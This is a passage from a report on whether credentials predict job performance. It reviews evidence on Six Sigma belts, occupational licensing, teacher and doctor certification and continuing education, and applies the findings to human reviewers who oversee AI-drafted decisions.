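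Six Sigma aims to reduce defects by making a process less variable. *Significant Factors of the Successful Lean Six-Sigma Implementation* (Papic, Mladjenovic and colleagues, 2017) traces it to Bill Smith's work at the electronics company Motorola in 1983. Motorola officially adopted it in 1987. General Electric followed in 1995 and turned it from a quality programme into a company-wide effort to cut costs. Many companies now combine it with Lean, a method for removing waste, and call the result Lean Six Sigma.

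Projects follow five steps known as DMAIC: define, measure, analyse, improve and control. Suppose an accounts department has to correct too many invoices. The project team defines the problem, then measures it by checking 1,000 invoices, and finds 80 with errors. It analyses the errors and finds that 50 of the 80 invoices lacked an order number. To improve the process, the team changes the form so that nobody can submit an invoice without an order number. It then controls the process by charting the error rate each week and naming someone to act if the rate rises.

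If the change removes all 50 of those errors, the rate falls from 80,000 to 30,000 per million invoices. The name Six Sigma refers to a much stricter target, conventionally 3.4 defects per million opportunities.

The belts divide up the work on such projects. The roles below combine descriptions from Purdue University, which sells belt courses, and Cecere's *The 5 Six Sigma Belts*.

| Belt | Typical training | Usual role |
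|---|---|---|
| White | One introductory session | Helps a team collect data |
| Yellow | A day or two | Maps processes and gathers data, and may run small projects |
| Green | A full course | Spends up to half of working time on improvement, often leading a team |
| Black | An advanced course, often with a real project | Works on Six Sigma full time, leads projects and mentors lower belts |
| Master Black | Extensive further training and practice | Coaches Black and Green Belts and advises senior executives |

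The roles of Six Sigma belts vary between companies. Cecere writes that Green Belts lead most project teams, but Easton and Rosenzweig (2015), in *Team leader experience in improvement teams*, write that Black Belts lead most teams and Green Belts mostly serve as members. In many companies, the Master Black Belts who train Black Belts also assess and certify them.

A belt gives its holder no power beyond what the company's rules grant. Much of the authority lies with the project champion, a senior manager who sets the project's focus and removes obstacles. Without a champion, a Black Belt may know exactly which form causes invoice errors and still be unable to change it.

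### One title, several standards

The American Society for Quality (ASQ) offers one of the best-known Black Belt certifications. Its *Six Sigma Black Belt Certification CSSBB* requires two completed projects, or one project and three years of relevant paid work. *Certification Requirements FAQs*, also from ASQ, excludes classroom simulations and any project that lacks measured costs and benefits before and after the change. Each project's champion, or another senior manager if the champion is unavailable, must sign a statement about the project.

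Candidates then take an open-book, multiple-choice exam, which tests whether they understand the method. The computer version has 165 questions, of which 150 count toward the score, and lasts a little over four hours. The evidence that candidates can use the method comes from the signed statement, and a manager who sponsored the project has some reason to call it a success.

Other organisations ask for much less. The certification company GSDC, in *Lean Six Sigma Black Belt Certification*, describes an exam of 40 multiple-choice questions, with no mandatory experience or training. The International Association for Six Sigma Certification (IASSC) sets a detailed written exam in statistics and process control but also has no prerequisites, according to *Certified Lean Six Sigma Black Belt (ICBB)* by DoD COOL, a US military guide to credentials. O*NET OnLine, the US government's database of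 occupations, lists more than two years of work experience as a requirement for the same IASSC belt, so an employer who looked it up could find conflicting accounts of whether its holder needed experience.

Even a single training company may offer both routes. At SSDSI, students can pass an internal exam, complete a real project within 180 days under a Master Black Belt's guidance, and present its measured effect. They can instead take the IASSC exam.

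No single body controls the belt titles. Motorola and General Electric had no interest in sharing a common standard with competitors, according to Process Excellence Network's *Setting a Standard for Lean Six Sigma Belt Certification*. The article adds that companies that judge a programme by its number of graduates have a reason to make certification easy. *Standards for Lean Six Sigma certification*, based on a survey and interviews, concluded that the variation in standards made it very difficult to judge the competence of a certified belt holder.

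The International Organization for Standardization tried to fix this in 2015 with ISO 18404, which defines the competencies of Green, Black and Master Black Belts. In *A study into the pros and cons of ISO 18404*, Antony, McDermott and colleagues (2021) report that the United States and Japan voted against the standard and that few organisations adopted it. Their web search found only two certified organisations, a British construction company and Dubai's electricity and water authority.

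The standard lists 23 competencies for Six Sigma, and Antony and colleagues point out that nobody had tested them scientifically. Wider adoption of the standard would have made belts easier to compare, but it would not have shown that people with those competencies ran better projects.

A standard from Fisher College of Business offers a more useful starting point by treating certification as a prediction of "future success based on an assessment of historical performance". On that view, a certifying body should be able to show that the people it passes later perform better than those it fails. A belt based on a real project at least uses the right kind of evidence for such a prediction.

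### Results for whole companies

Studies of company performance usually compare firms that adopted Six Sigma with similar firms that did not, before and after the year of adoption. The choice of comparison firms matters because a company may adopt Six Sigma when its profits are unusually low and likely to recover anyway. Swink and Jacobs (2012) dealt with this by matching 200 adopters to other firms on combinations of industry, size and pre-adoption return on assets, which is profit relative to the value of what a company owns.

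Shafer and Moeller (2012), in *The effects of Six Sigma on corporate performance*, followed 84 firms that adopted Six Sigma, from three years before adoption to six years after it. They compared these firms with their industries and with control firms. The adopters had higher employee productivity at particular points in time, and their productivity also improved faster. They did not use their assets more efficiently than the control firms, and Shafer and Moeller found no sign that Six Sigma had harmed performance.

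The productivity measures were sales and operating income per employee. A successful project can raise both, but so can redundancies or outsourcing. If adopters also restructured in other ways, part of the gain may not come from Six Sigma.

Gains for shareholders took longer to appear. *Six Sigma, stock returns and operating performance* compared 108 Fortune 500 companies that used Six Sigma with 108 others of similar size and industry. The Six Sigma companies' stock returns took at least four years to begin outperforming. Much else can change in a large company over that time, which makes the cause harder to identify.

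All of these studies test the effect of adopting a whole programme. A company that does this trains people and awards belts, but it also chooses problems to fix, releases staff from other work, collects better data and gives senior managers a stake in the results. Any of these could raise productivity. A company that ran the same projects under equally experienced managers without belts might have gained just as much. To isolate the effect of a belt, researchers would have to compare people with and without belts who had similar projects, time and support.

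### Which project leaders succeed?

In an earlier study, *The role of experience in six sigma project success* (2012), Easton and Rosenzweig looked more closely at individuals. They used six years of records of successful and failed projects at a large American maker of consumer products to examine four kinds of experience: the team leader's, the individual members', the organisation's, and the time team members had spent working together.

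The leader's experience had the strongest relationship with success, followed by the organisation's. Once the researchers accounted for these two, neither the members' experience nor their familiarity with one another helped predict success. Easton and Rosenzweig suggest that a well-developed method may make familiarity less important, presumably because people who have never met can still follow the same five steps.

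Their 2015 study looked more closely at the leaders of 152 team projects at a company described the same way. Leaders did better if they had already led projects that needed a similar problem-solving approach, and if they were well connected through earlier projects. Having worked with members of the current team made no difference. According to Emory University's *Team leader experience in improvement teams*, the benefit came from having worked with a variety of people.

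A leader's experience with the same type of project helped less as the organisation gained experience, while the leader's connections remained just as useful. A possible explanation is that an experienced organisation can supply some of the technical knowledge a new leader lacks, but cannot supply contacts as easily.

These findings are correlations in company records. Managers may give more projects to leaders who were good from the start, so experience may partly reflect earlier talent. Because the studies measured experience rather than belt level, they cannot show whether a Black Belt outperforms a Green Belt with the same history. They do suggest that an employer should ask what projects a belt holder has led.

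Papic and colleagues tried to separate a leader's competence from the conditions of the project. They analysed 256 projects in 39 business units of Intier, a maker of car interiors, and grouped the projects by whether the Black Belts' competence was high or low and whether the project was well or poorly chosen. They also recorded each project's type, complexity, duration and management support.

Competence had the largest influence on whether projects finished on time, met their target for reducing defects and succeeded overall. Project choice and complexity were also among the strongest influences on financial results. Papic and colleagues name management support as the other main factor in success. But they describe its influence on financial results, defects and overall success as relatively small when discussing their charts, so their evidence on support is unclear.

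All the projects had Black Belts, and the researchers compared people from the same waves of training. If competence still varied enough to be the strongest predictor, Intier could infer fairly little from the title about which of its Black Belts would succeed.

But this study has serious weaknesses. Papic and colleagues do not explain how competence was rated. If managers rated the Black Belts after seeing how their projects turned out, the ratings would predict success almost by definition. The statistical models account for 88% to 89% of the variation in results, which is remarkably high for workplace data and adds to this suspicion. The sample was also not fully random and came from one company.

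Chamblee, in *An Assessment of Leadership Traits and the Success of Six Sigma Projects*, also found differences within each belt. More effective Green Belts and Black Belts reported stronger support from upper management than less effective leaders with the same belt, and the more effective Black Belts also reported more project experience. The leaders reported this themselves, and those whose projects went well may remember their managers as more helpful.

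More recent work still focuses on projects. Zhang and Witt (2025) examined 13 projects in nine small and medium-sized firms to replicate a study by Nair, Malhotra and Ahire of ten projects in seven large firms. The original study linked success to a wider scope of analysis, clear metrics and cooperation between departments. None of this research compares belt levels while holding experience, project choice and management support constant.

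### The case for and against belts

A good belt programme changes a person's job as well as their knowledge. A Green Belt may spend up to half the working week on improvement work, and a Black Belt may spend all of it. Everyone on the team uses the same method, which makes it easier to work with strangers and to see which step a team has neglected. ANSI describes Master Black Belts coaching Black Belts, who in turn coach Green Belts. Because the team measures the process before and after a change, it can discover that its idea failed.

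Requiring a completed project for the belt strengthens this case. Leading projects seems to be the experience that matters most, and the requirement makes candidates start leading them while someone more senior can still correct their mistakes. Even if the exam taught them nothing, the scheme could improve their work by giving them time, a mentor and a real problem. Belts that require only an exam lack this advantage unless the employer provides those three things.

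Reported savings are open to question because companies often calculate them for their own projects. In a survey by the trade website iSixSigma, 63% of respondents were confident or mostly confident in the accuracy of their company's figures for Black Belt projects. Another 31% were somewhat confident, and 6% were not at all confident. The survey didn't test whether the figures were accurate, and respondents who work in Six Sigma have a stake in them. Independent checks by finance staff would help, but the staff would still have to estimate what costs would have been without the project.

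Papic and colleagues add that people can disagree about whether a project succeeded. A Black Belt may meet the defect target on time, while the champion considers the project a failure because market conditions changed and the expected savings never came.

Selection bias is a harder problem. Companies have good reason to choose promising employees for Black Belt training, and Papic and colleagues recommend choosing candidates carefully. Comparing Black Belts with other employees would therefore exaggerate the effect of the training.

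Process programmes may also do harm that project savings don't measure. Benner and Tushman found that they can displace exploration, the search for new products and ways of working whose benefits are uncertain. A team rewarded for quick, measurable savings has little reason to explore. Their research concerned process management in general, so it does not show that belts cause this. Shafer and Moeller's finding of no harm to company performance is only partly reassuring, because lost innovation could take more than six years to affect the accounts.

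### From improvement projects to oversight

A Black Belt and an AI overseer both deal with errors, but they do different jobs. The Black Belt works on a chosen problem for weeks or months, usually with a team, to stop a process from producing defects. The housing officer from the earlier example has a few minutes to decide whether a draft is wrong. She cannot choose drafts that suit her skills, and most of the drafts she sees contain no error.

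The invoice team also finds out within weeks whether the error rate fell, whereas the officer may never hear that she approved a wrongful refusal if the applicant does not appeal. She could review thousands of drafts without discovering that she keeps missing the same mistake. The benefit that Easton and Rosenzweig found from experience may therefore not carry over to oversight unless the employer arranges for overseers to learn what they missed.

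Six Sigma methods are better suited to improving the AI system than to checking individual drafts. A Black Belt at the housing office could ask experienced officers to decide a random sample of applications without seeing the AI's drafts, then compare their decisions with the drafts and look for a pattern in the disagreements. If the system often misread income from self-employment, the office could send all applications with such income to a specialist while the developer fixed the fault. This is systemic oversight in Gaube and colleagues' sense. It could spare officers many errors, but it takes a different skill from spotting a wrong draft.

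The conditions that support a good Six Sigma belt transfer to AI oversight better than the belt itself. An employer could give each new overseer protected time and an experienced colleague to review her decisions with her. Rydoo's self-assigned AI belts use the colours but require neither a supervised project nor a measured result. For an overseer, the measured result would be her detection and false alarm rates, which the office can calculate only if someone else has established which drafts were right.

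## Does licensing make practitioners better at their work?

Stricter licensing usually raises pay and prices, and most studies find no improvement in the quality of the work. But early American licensing laws for midwives reduced deaths in childbirth, probably because the previous standard was so low. Doctors who score higher on their certification exam also have lower patient death rates, although that doesn't show the exam made them better.

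### How researchers isolate a licence's effect

Comparing licensed and unlicensed workers in the same occupation is an unreliable way to tell whether licensing improves performance. Licence holders, like Black Belts, may have been more able to begin with. They may also do different work, so a licensed electrician who takes on difficult jobs could leave more faults behind than an unlicensed one who only changes light fittings.

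Economists therefore prefer to compare places with different rules. American states set most licensing rules themselves, and their differences can look arbitrary. For example, Minnesota licenses dental assistants but neighbouring Wisconsin does not (Kleiner and Soltas, 2019, *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*). Some researchers look only at businesses close to a state border, since those on either side probably have similar customers and costs.

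Another approach compares states that pass a licensing law with states that don't, before and after the law takes effect. Suppose two states each have 10 botched jobs per 100. One introduces a licence and its rate falls to 7, while the other changes nothing and its rate falls to 9. The estimated effect of the licence is the difference between the two changes, (7 − 10) − (9 − 10), or 2 fewer botched jobs per 100. This estimate would be wrong if the first state had already been improving faster, or if it introduced another reform at the same time.

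The quality of practitioners' work is much harder to measure than their pay, which they can report in a survey. Customers can't see the wiring inside a wall, serious failures are rare, and several people may share responsibility for the result. Researchers often have to rely on online ratings or facts about practitioners' backgrounds, and the quality of the work may change without affecting either.

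### Home services and local trades

*The influence of occupational licensing and regulation* (Kleiner, 2017), a review of research on the US and Europe, found clear effects on pay and prices but few signs of better service. Licensing raised prices by 5% to 33%, depending on the occupation and the place. Even in widely licensed occupations, tougher requirements had few effects on health or quality, and these were typically small.

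Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, tested whether licensing makes practitioners better at their work, using more than a million requests from an American website for hiring plumbers, painters and other home-service professionals. They scored how strict each state's rules were for each occupation. Massachusetts required painting contractors only to pay $250, while Rhode Island required plumbers to be at least 22, pay $737, attend five hours of classes, have five years of experience and pass two exams.

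Raising licensing strictness by one standard deviation, roughly the step from Oregon's rules for pest controllers to Rhode Island's for plumbers, increased the price customers paid by 3.2%. It did not measurably change how many customers left a five-star review or came back with another request. The study covered more than 120,000 hires, so it is unlikely to have missed a rise of much more than one percentage point in five-star reviews.

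The results for expensive jobs are slightly more favourable to licensing. For jobs with a predicted price above $1,000, the same increase in strictness raised prices by more than a fifth, and the share of five-star reviews rose by one or two percentage points. The better reviews could be due to chance, but licensing may matter more when the work is complex.

Customers paid little attention to the licences. Professionals uploaded proof of a licence, which the website checked and then displayed, typically about six days later. Customers were no more likely to hire a professional once the licence appeared, but a first review did make a difference. In the published version of the study, Farronato and colleagues (2024) also report some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes. If so, licensing may add less on a website with many reviews than in work like the housing officer's,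 where applicants seldom rate the person who checked their file.

Star ratings also miss some harms that licensing is meant to prevent. Farronato and colleagues give the example of a roofer who ignores basic safety measures, which the customer may not discover until long after leaving a review. They add that their data might not reveal extremely rare but serious mistakes.

The Institute for Justice, an American law firm that campaigns against licensing, compared ratings on the review site Yelp for businesses near state borders. It made nine comparisons across six occupations: interior designers, locksmiths, manicurists, tree trimmers, barbers and cosmetologists. Seven showed no significant difference. In the other two, cosmetologists in New York had better ratings than those in Connecticut and New Jersey, where the rules are stricter.

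The institute uses these results to argue that lawmakers should repeal licences that aren't needed to protect the public. Its findings match those of researchers who are not campaigning for repeal. However, Yelp ratings measure quality better in some of these occupations than in others, because customers can judge a manicure immediately but may not notice a badly fitted lock until a burglary.

Kleiner and Soltas inferred how much customers valued licensed work from changes in wages and employment rather than from ratings. They compared occupations across states by the share of workers who held a licence. They estimated that licensing a whole occupation in a state raised its wages by 15% and reduced its employment by 29%.

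Kleiner and Soltas estimate that customers' greater willingness to pay offsets about 80% of the price increase caused by licensing. If a licence raised the price of a job from $100 to $110, for example, customers would value the job about $8 more and end up about $2 worse off. Workers lose more than customers, mainly because higher wages cover only about 60% of the cost of the required training. Overall, they put the loss at 12% of the total benefit that workers and customers get from the occupation.

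This study often supports licensing more than the overall loss it reports suggests, since customers apparently get something for most of the extra price. But they may pay more because they believe a licence means better work, whether or not it does. The model assumes that customers judge correctly and that bad work harms nobody else. The study also covers only occupations that some states license and others don't, which excludes doctors and lawyers.

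### Teachers

By 1999, 41 American states required new public school teachers to pass a standardised test. Angrist and Guryan (2007), in *Does teacher testing raise teacher quality?*, used national surveys conducted between 1987 and 2000 to see what changed when states introduced this requirement. Teachers' pay rose by 3% to 5%, according to *Teacher Certification Raises Salaries but not Quality* (2003), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version of the paper.

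Teachers hired under the new rules were no more likely to have attended a selective college or to teach a subject they had studied. The share of new teachers who were Hispanic appears to have fallen. Someone from a less selective college may teach very well, so these findings about teachers' backgrounds are only indirect evidence about what happened in classrooms.

Angrist and Guryan explain why even an accurate test might not raise average teacher quality. It keeps out some weak applicants, but it also discourages strong applicants who have other good options. An applicant who is indifferent to risk will take the test only if p(w − a) ≥ c, where p is her chance of passing, w is a teacher's pay, a is what she could earn elsewhere, and c is the cost of preparing for and taking the test.

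A licensing test can deter the applicants most likely to pass it. Suppose teaching pays $50,000 and the test costs $1,500 in time and fees. An applicant who has a 90% chance of passing and could earn $49,000 elsewhere has an expected gain of $900 before the cost of the test, so she doesn't apply. Another applicant has a 50% chance of passing but could earn only $40,000 elsewhere. His expected gain is $5,000 before the cost, so he applies. An employer that requires experienced caseworkers to take an exam before they can review AI drafts may lose some of its best candidates in the same way, especially if the role brings no extra pay.

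A less accurate test also fails some people whom schools would want to hire. Angrist and Guryan suspect that this happens often. They report that one widely used teacher test strongly favours graduates of education schools, even though they tend to be academically weak.

In *What does certification tell us about teacher effectiveness?*, Kane, Rockoff and Staiger (2008) used six years of pupils' maths and reading scores from New York City, which had hired many teachers without the usual certification. They adjusted for pupils' earlier scores and backgrounds, their classmates and their schools.

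Pupils of uncertified teachers did about as well as pupils of certified teachers. The same was true in maths for pupils of the Teaching Fellows, whom the city chose competitively and sent into classrooms after seven weeks of summer training. The few significant differences between groups of teachers were at most 0.02 standard deviations of pupils' scores. By contrast, the best quarter of elementary maths teachers raised scores by 0.33 standard deviations more than the worst quarter.

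The city did not assign pupils to teachers at random, and uncertified teachers tended to work in schools with weaker results, so the adjustments may not have removed every difference between the pupils. Even so, the gap between certified and uncertified teachers appeared much smaller than the differences between individual teachers, and only a large error in the adjustments would make the two similar in size.

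Kane and colleagues conclude that performance in the first two years is a more reliable guide to a teacher's later effectiveness.

### Midwives and deaths in childbirth

The best evidence that licensing can improve results comes from American midwifery between 1900 and 1940, which Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) studied in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*. They had figures for maternal deaths before and after a licensing law in 18 states. Before a state passed such a law, anyone could work as a midwife. Women usually gave birth at home with one midwife or doctor in charge, so that person's work is easier to connect with the outcome than it would be in a modern hospital.

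Introducing a licence for midwives reduced maternal deaths by about 7% to 8%. Maternal deaths averaged about 650 per 100,000 live births during the period, so this is roughly 50 fewer deaths per 100,000. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War, so if the laws changed only midwives' work, deaths among the women they attended would have fallen by about 18%.

Anderson and colleagues checked several other explanations. Maternal deaths had not been falling unusually fast in these states just before the laws took effect. The laws also made no clear difference to deaths from tetanus, or from sepsis unrelated to childbirth, which should have fallen too if better general hygiene explained the drop in maternal deaths. The estimated effect was larger in cities, where officials reportedly enforced the laws more strictly.

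State licensing laws for midwives varied greatly. Mississippi required no exam and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases. California required applicants to graduate from a midwifery school and pass a state exam.

Even the mildest laws, which let midwives qualify after basic instruction from a nurse or county health officer, reduced deaths by about 5%. Laws that required an exam had about the same effect. Requiring graduation from a midwifery school may have reduced deaths more, but the estimate is too imprecise to confirm this.

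Some states also banned midwives from using forceps or giving drugs, and some required them to call a doctor when labour became abnormal. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from limiting what midwives did. Maternal deaths from childbed fever and from other causes both fell. Anderson and colleagues suggest that licensed midwives practised better hygiene, recognised complications and sought help in time.

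Later research on healthcare is less encouraging. Anderson and colleagues describe a study by Kleiner and Kudrle, which found that US Air Force recruits from states with the strictest licensing rules for dentists had no healthier teeth than other recruits, although the rules seem to have raised the price of basic dental services. The study compared strict licensing with looser licensing, whereas the midwifery laws introduced a standard where there had been none.

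Modern midwifery laws can also aim to give women more choice. Kiser used birth records from 1989 to 2021 to study states that began licensing midwives who were not nurses. Home births increased by 20% to 30%, with little evidence of an effect on the health of mothers or babies. Since the licences did give women more choice, the lack of measurable harm could count as a success even if care did not become safer.

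### Doctors' exam scores and patient deaths

Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, studied 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who specialise in caring for hospital inpatients. Their data covered 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme mainly for older people. They compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for differences between patients.

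Patients whose doctors had scored in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients whose doctors had scored in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). Overall, 3.5% of patients died within seven days, so the difference was about 3 deaths per 1,000 stays. Patients of the top-scoring doctors were also 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within seven days.

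After 30 days, the relative difference in deaths had shrunk to 3.5%. But more patients had died by then, so the gap was still about 3 per 1,000. This suggests that the higher-scoring doctors were not merely delaying deaths by a few days. However, their patients were just as likely as others to return to hospital within 30 days.

The doctors' training programmes had also rated their competence at the end of training. These ratings did not significantly predict any of the outcomes, even when they concerned medical knowledge, which the exam also tests. This is a reason for caution about schemes that rely on a manager's judgement, as ASQ's Black Belt certification partly does.

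Gray and some of the other researchers work for the American Board of Internal Medicine, which produces the exam. In *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), the board writes that you can "draw a straight line" from good exam results to good patient outcomes. That goes too far. More knowledgeable doctors had better patient outcomes, but the study can't show whether preparing for the exam improved their work.

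The study doesn't test the value of the pass mark either. Medical Xpress' *New analysis links resident physicians' exam scores to patient survival* (2024) reports that even scores in the bottom quarter were passing grades. If so, a hospital that checked only whether its doctors had passed would miss the difference that Gray and colleagues found. The board also cites earlier studies in which patients with heart attacks or heart failure died less often under certified doctors. These studies are closer to a test of certification itself, although certified and uncertified doctors may differ in other ways.

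Another study compared more than 1,750 doctors' scores on the US medical licensing exam with the outcomes of nearly 200,000 hospital stays under their care in Pennsylvania. Patients of higher-scoring doctors died less often and went home sooner, according to *New Study* (2023), an announcement by the exam programme, USMLE. *Journal Club* (2024), a post on the blog The Sheriff of Sodium, objects that the researchers had links to the National Board of Medical Examiners and that exam fees paid for the study.

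The blogger's stronger objections are to the study's design. A hospital patient's outcome depends on many people, and doctors with higher scores tend to get into better training programmes, so the training may explain their results. In the same statistical model, having a female doctor predicted a much larger reduction in deaths than having a high-scoring one. The blogger takes this as a sign that other differences between doctors or patients affected the results.

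Some of these criticisms apply less to Gray and colleagues' study because it compares doctors in the same hospital. It included only hospitalists, while the Pennsylvania study excluded doctors who identified themselves as hospitalists. But patients in both studies also relied on nurses and other doctors, so neither study isolates one doctor's contribution as well as the midwifery study does.

### When does a minimum standard help?

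The midwifery laws probably worked because many midwives had no formal training and a few simple practices could save lives. A short lesson could teach them to keep their hands clean and to call a doctor when something went wrong. Officials could refuse a licence to applicants who seemed unlikely to follow these practices.

Most of the studies that found no benefit looked at cases where standards were already higher. American dentists, for example, already needed a licence in every state, so stricter rules could only improve on existing ones. Bad reviews may also drive some tradespeople who do poor work out of business, even without licensing.

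The doctors' exam, by contrast, detected useful differences among people who had already completed years of training. This may be because the exam is closely connected to medical work, but none of these studies compared exams by how close they were to the work. The midwifery laws provide no clear evidence that adding an exam helps.

Employers can currently assign almost anyone to oversee an AI system, so a minimum standard might help there too. Some reviewers may not know how to override a draft, or that the system can leave out important facts. A short course and a practical check could fix both problems.

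But automation bias has no known remedy as simple as washing hands. The physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI still did much worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. An employer might gain more by copying the midwives' duty to call a doctor. It could, for instance, require the housing officer to send certain kinds of difficult files to a specialist, even if she felt confident about the draft.

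### Do higher grades mark better work?

A minimum standard can succeed by keeping out the worst practitioners, even if it doesn't distinguish among the rest. A tiered scheme is meant to show that people at each level are better than those below, which requires much more accurate assessment.

Suppose an exam score can be up to 10 points too high or too low. A candidate whose true ability is 80 will score between 70 and 90, which always clears a pass mark of 50. But if the scheme awards bronze from 50, silver from 75 and gold from 85, the same candidate could receive any of the three.

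National Board certification is a voluntary credential for experienced American teachers, beyond the licence their state requires. Candidates submit videos of their lessons with written analyses, and take tests in their subject. In a 2007 study of elementary schools in North Carolina, Goldhaber and Anthony found that teachers who earned the credential were generally more effective than those who tried and failed, and than those who never applied. They found no evidence that going through the process made teachers more effective.

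In a later experiment in Los Angeles, Kane, Staiger and two other researchers randomly assigned classes to teachers. Pupils did better with highly rated applicants for the credential than with comparison teachers, and worse with poorly rated applicants. The credential therefore seems to identify good teachers, which helps schools decide whom to hire, but schools have less reason to expect better lessons from paying for their existing teachers to apply.

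The Los Angeles result also shows the risk of judging people by their lack of a voluntary credential. Teachers without one include those who failed and those who never applied, and the two groups can perform very differently. Similarly, a Rydoo employee with a yellow belt may be unable to meet the green belt's standard or may not have tried.

Electricians' grades depend more on supervised practice. An apprentice learns on the job under a qualified electrician, usually for several years. A journeyman can work without that supervision, typically after passing an exam. Many American states also have a master grade, which requires more experience and usually another exam. A master can take responsibility for larger projects and other people's work. The rules vary by state, but moving up a grade generally changes what an electrician may do.

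Masters may take on harder jobs than journeymen, so simply counting the faults in each group's work would be misleading. Research on electricians' licences has compared states instead. *Stages of Occupational Regulation* (Kleiner, 2013) examined how the strictness of state rules related to injuries and deaths among electricians and plumbers between 1992 and 2007. Farronato and colleagues list electricians among the occupations for which earlier studies found that stricter licensing had no effect on quality or a negative one. Comparisons between states cannot show whether a master wires a house more safely than a journeyman, or whether earning the higher grade improved the master's work.

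The electrical trade offers a useful model for giving credentials authority. In his account of British licensing, Kleiner explains that an unlicensed electrician can do many installations, but a licensed one must inspect them and certify that they are safe. The inspector's job is close to an AI overseer's, since both check work they did not do and decide whether to approve it.

A housing office could likewise let only officers above a certain level approve refusals of aid. It would first need to check whether those officers reject more of the wrong drafts without rejecting many more of the right ones. Otherwise, colleagues might check less carefully because they trust a senior officer who is no better at finding errors.

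## Does continuing education keep practitioners competent?

An officer who catches more wrong drafts than her colleagues when she earns a senior grade may not still do so two years later. To address this, certifying bodies make people renew their credentials, usually through further education or another test. But on average, courses improve professional practice only slightly, and patient outcomes even less. American doctors who had to renew their certificates gave about the same quality of care as doctors who were exempt. Hospital staff had to notice deceptive emails while doing other work, which is somewhat like overseeing AI, and training reduced their failures by less than two percentage points.

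### What each kind of renewal can show

Many professions measure continuing education in hours. Peri and Eisenberg (2025), in *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA*, explain that American doctors typically earn one credit for each hour of education. Credits earned this way confirm attendance but don't measure learning.

A periodic exam tests what a doctor knows on the day. According to Peri and Eisenberg, critics complain that it encourages doctors to cram and then forget. A practice review assesses a doctor's actual work, for instance by checking how many of their diabetic patients had the recommended blood tests. It costs more than an exam, and the results are harder to interpret because some doctors have sicker patients.

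These methods differ because knowing something, showing it in a test and applying it at work are separate achievements. The housing officer may know that her AI system misreads income from self-employment, and may find that error in a practice file when an examiner asks her to look for mistakes. With 60 drafts waiting, she could still approve a refusal that contains it.

*The GP tests of competence assessment* (Jayaweera, Potts and colleagues, 2018) describes how Britain's General Medical Council tests family doctors whose fitness to practise is under investigation. The doctors take a written knowledge test, a practical exam and a set of simulated consultations. The last two require them to show their skills, but doctors may take more care than usual when they know an examiner is watching.

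### How much do courses change practice?

*Continuing education meetings and workshops*, a Cochrane review by Forsetlund, O'Brien and colleagues (2021), covers 215 randomised trials of courses, seminars and workshops. More than 28,000 health professionals took part, most of them doctors. In the trials where researchers recorded whether professionals followed a recommended practice, the median improvement over no course was 4 percentage points.

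If doctors give the recommended treatment to 60 of every 100 patients who need it, a typical course would raise that to 64. The mean improvement was higher, at 6.8 percentage points, because some courses did much better than the rest. A quarter of the comparisons showed a gain of more than 13 points, and another quarter showed a gain of less than 0.3 points or none.

The median improvement in patients' health was 0.1 percentage points, or one extra patient per 1,000, although the mean was 3.3 points. Both figures come from only 15 comparisons. Part of the gap between improvements in practice and improvements in health is unavoidable, since some patients would recover without the recommended treatment and others won't recover with it.

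Courses also seem to change knowledge more than behaviour. *Effective in-service training design and delivery*, a review of workplace training in healthcare, summarises a meta-analysis in which Mansouri and Lockyer pooled 31 studies and found a medium effect on doctors' knowledge but only a small one on their performance and their patients' health. A certifying body that tests people at the end of a course will therefore tend to overestimate how much the course will change their work.

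Forsetlund and colleagues looked for features associated with larger improvements. Courses appeared to work better when they were short and well attended, when respected colleagues taught them, and when participants had been performing poorly beforehand. Simple behaviours changed more than complex ones, and getting people to start doing something worked better than getting them to stop. Goal setting and feedback were also associated with larger improvements.

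If these patterns apply to AI oversight, a course that teaches the housing officer to check every income figure against the applicant's payslip should help more than one that tells her to stop trusting the system. The evidence is weak, however, because the courses compared usually differed in more than one feature.

Lectures were associated with larger improvements than interactive teaching, which contradicts common advice. Mansouri and Lockyer had found the reverse. Only a few trials compared the two directly, and Forsetlund and colleagues judged those trials too weak to settle the question.

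### Doctors with and without expiring certificates

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) accidentally created an unusually good test of renewal. Until 1990, it issued lifetime certificates. Doctors certified after that had to renew every ten years, while their slightly older colleagues remained exempt.

*Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (Gray et al., 2014) compared 956 internists certified in 1991, who had to renew in 2001, with 974 certified in 1989, who never had to. The researchers counted the hospital stays, before and after the renewal date, that good outpatient care might have prevented.

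Among patients of the doctors who had to renew, these stays rose from 37.9 to 61.8 per 1,000 a year, compared with a rise from 37.0 to 61.4 among patients of the exempt doctors. After adjustment, the increases differed by only 0.1 per 1,000 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.9), so any benefit from the requirement was probably smaller than 2 stays per 1,000.

The requirement may have made care cheaper. Annual costs per patient grew by $167 less among doctors who had to renew than among those who didn't, a difference of about 2.5% of the average cost. Preventable hospital stays rose about equally in both groups, so the doctors who had to renew may have ordered fewer unnecessary tests or treatments, but the cost figures alone can't confirm that.

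Also in 2014, Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, in *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, compared 71 internists with time-limited certificates to 34 whose certificates did not expire, at four medical centres for American veterans. The two groups did equally well on ten measures of care, including cancer screening and control of blood pressure. With so few doctors, the study could have missed moderate differences on several measures.

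Both studies tested the requirement to renew certificates, not whether learning helps. Exempt doctors could still read journals and attend courses, and some doctors who had to renew may have let their certificates lapse.

Doctors who maintain their certification perform slightly better than those who don't. *Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status* covers 1,260 internists certified in 1991, of whom 474 had not maintained their certification 20 years later. Patients of the doctors who had maintained it were more likely to receive several recommended tests. For example, 72.0% had regular mammograms, compared with 67.8% of the other doctors' patients. But conscientious doctors may be more likely both to renew and to order the tests, and the advantage in quality did not appear when doctors' certification dates determined who had to renew.

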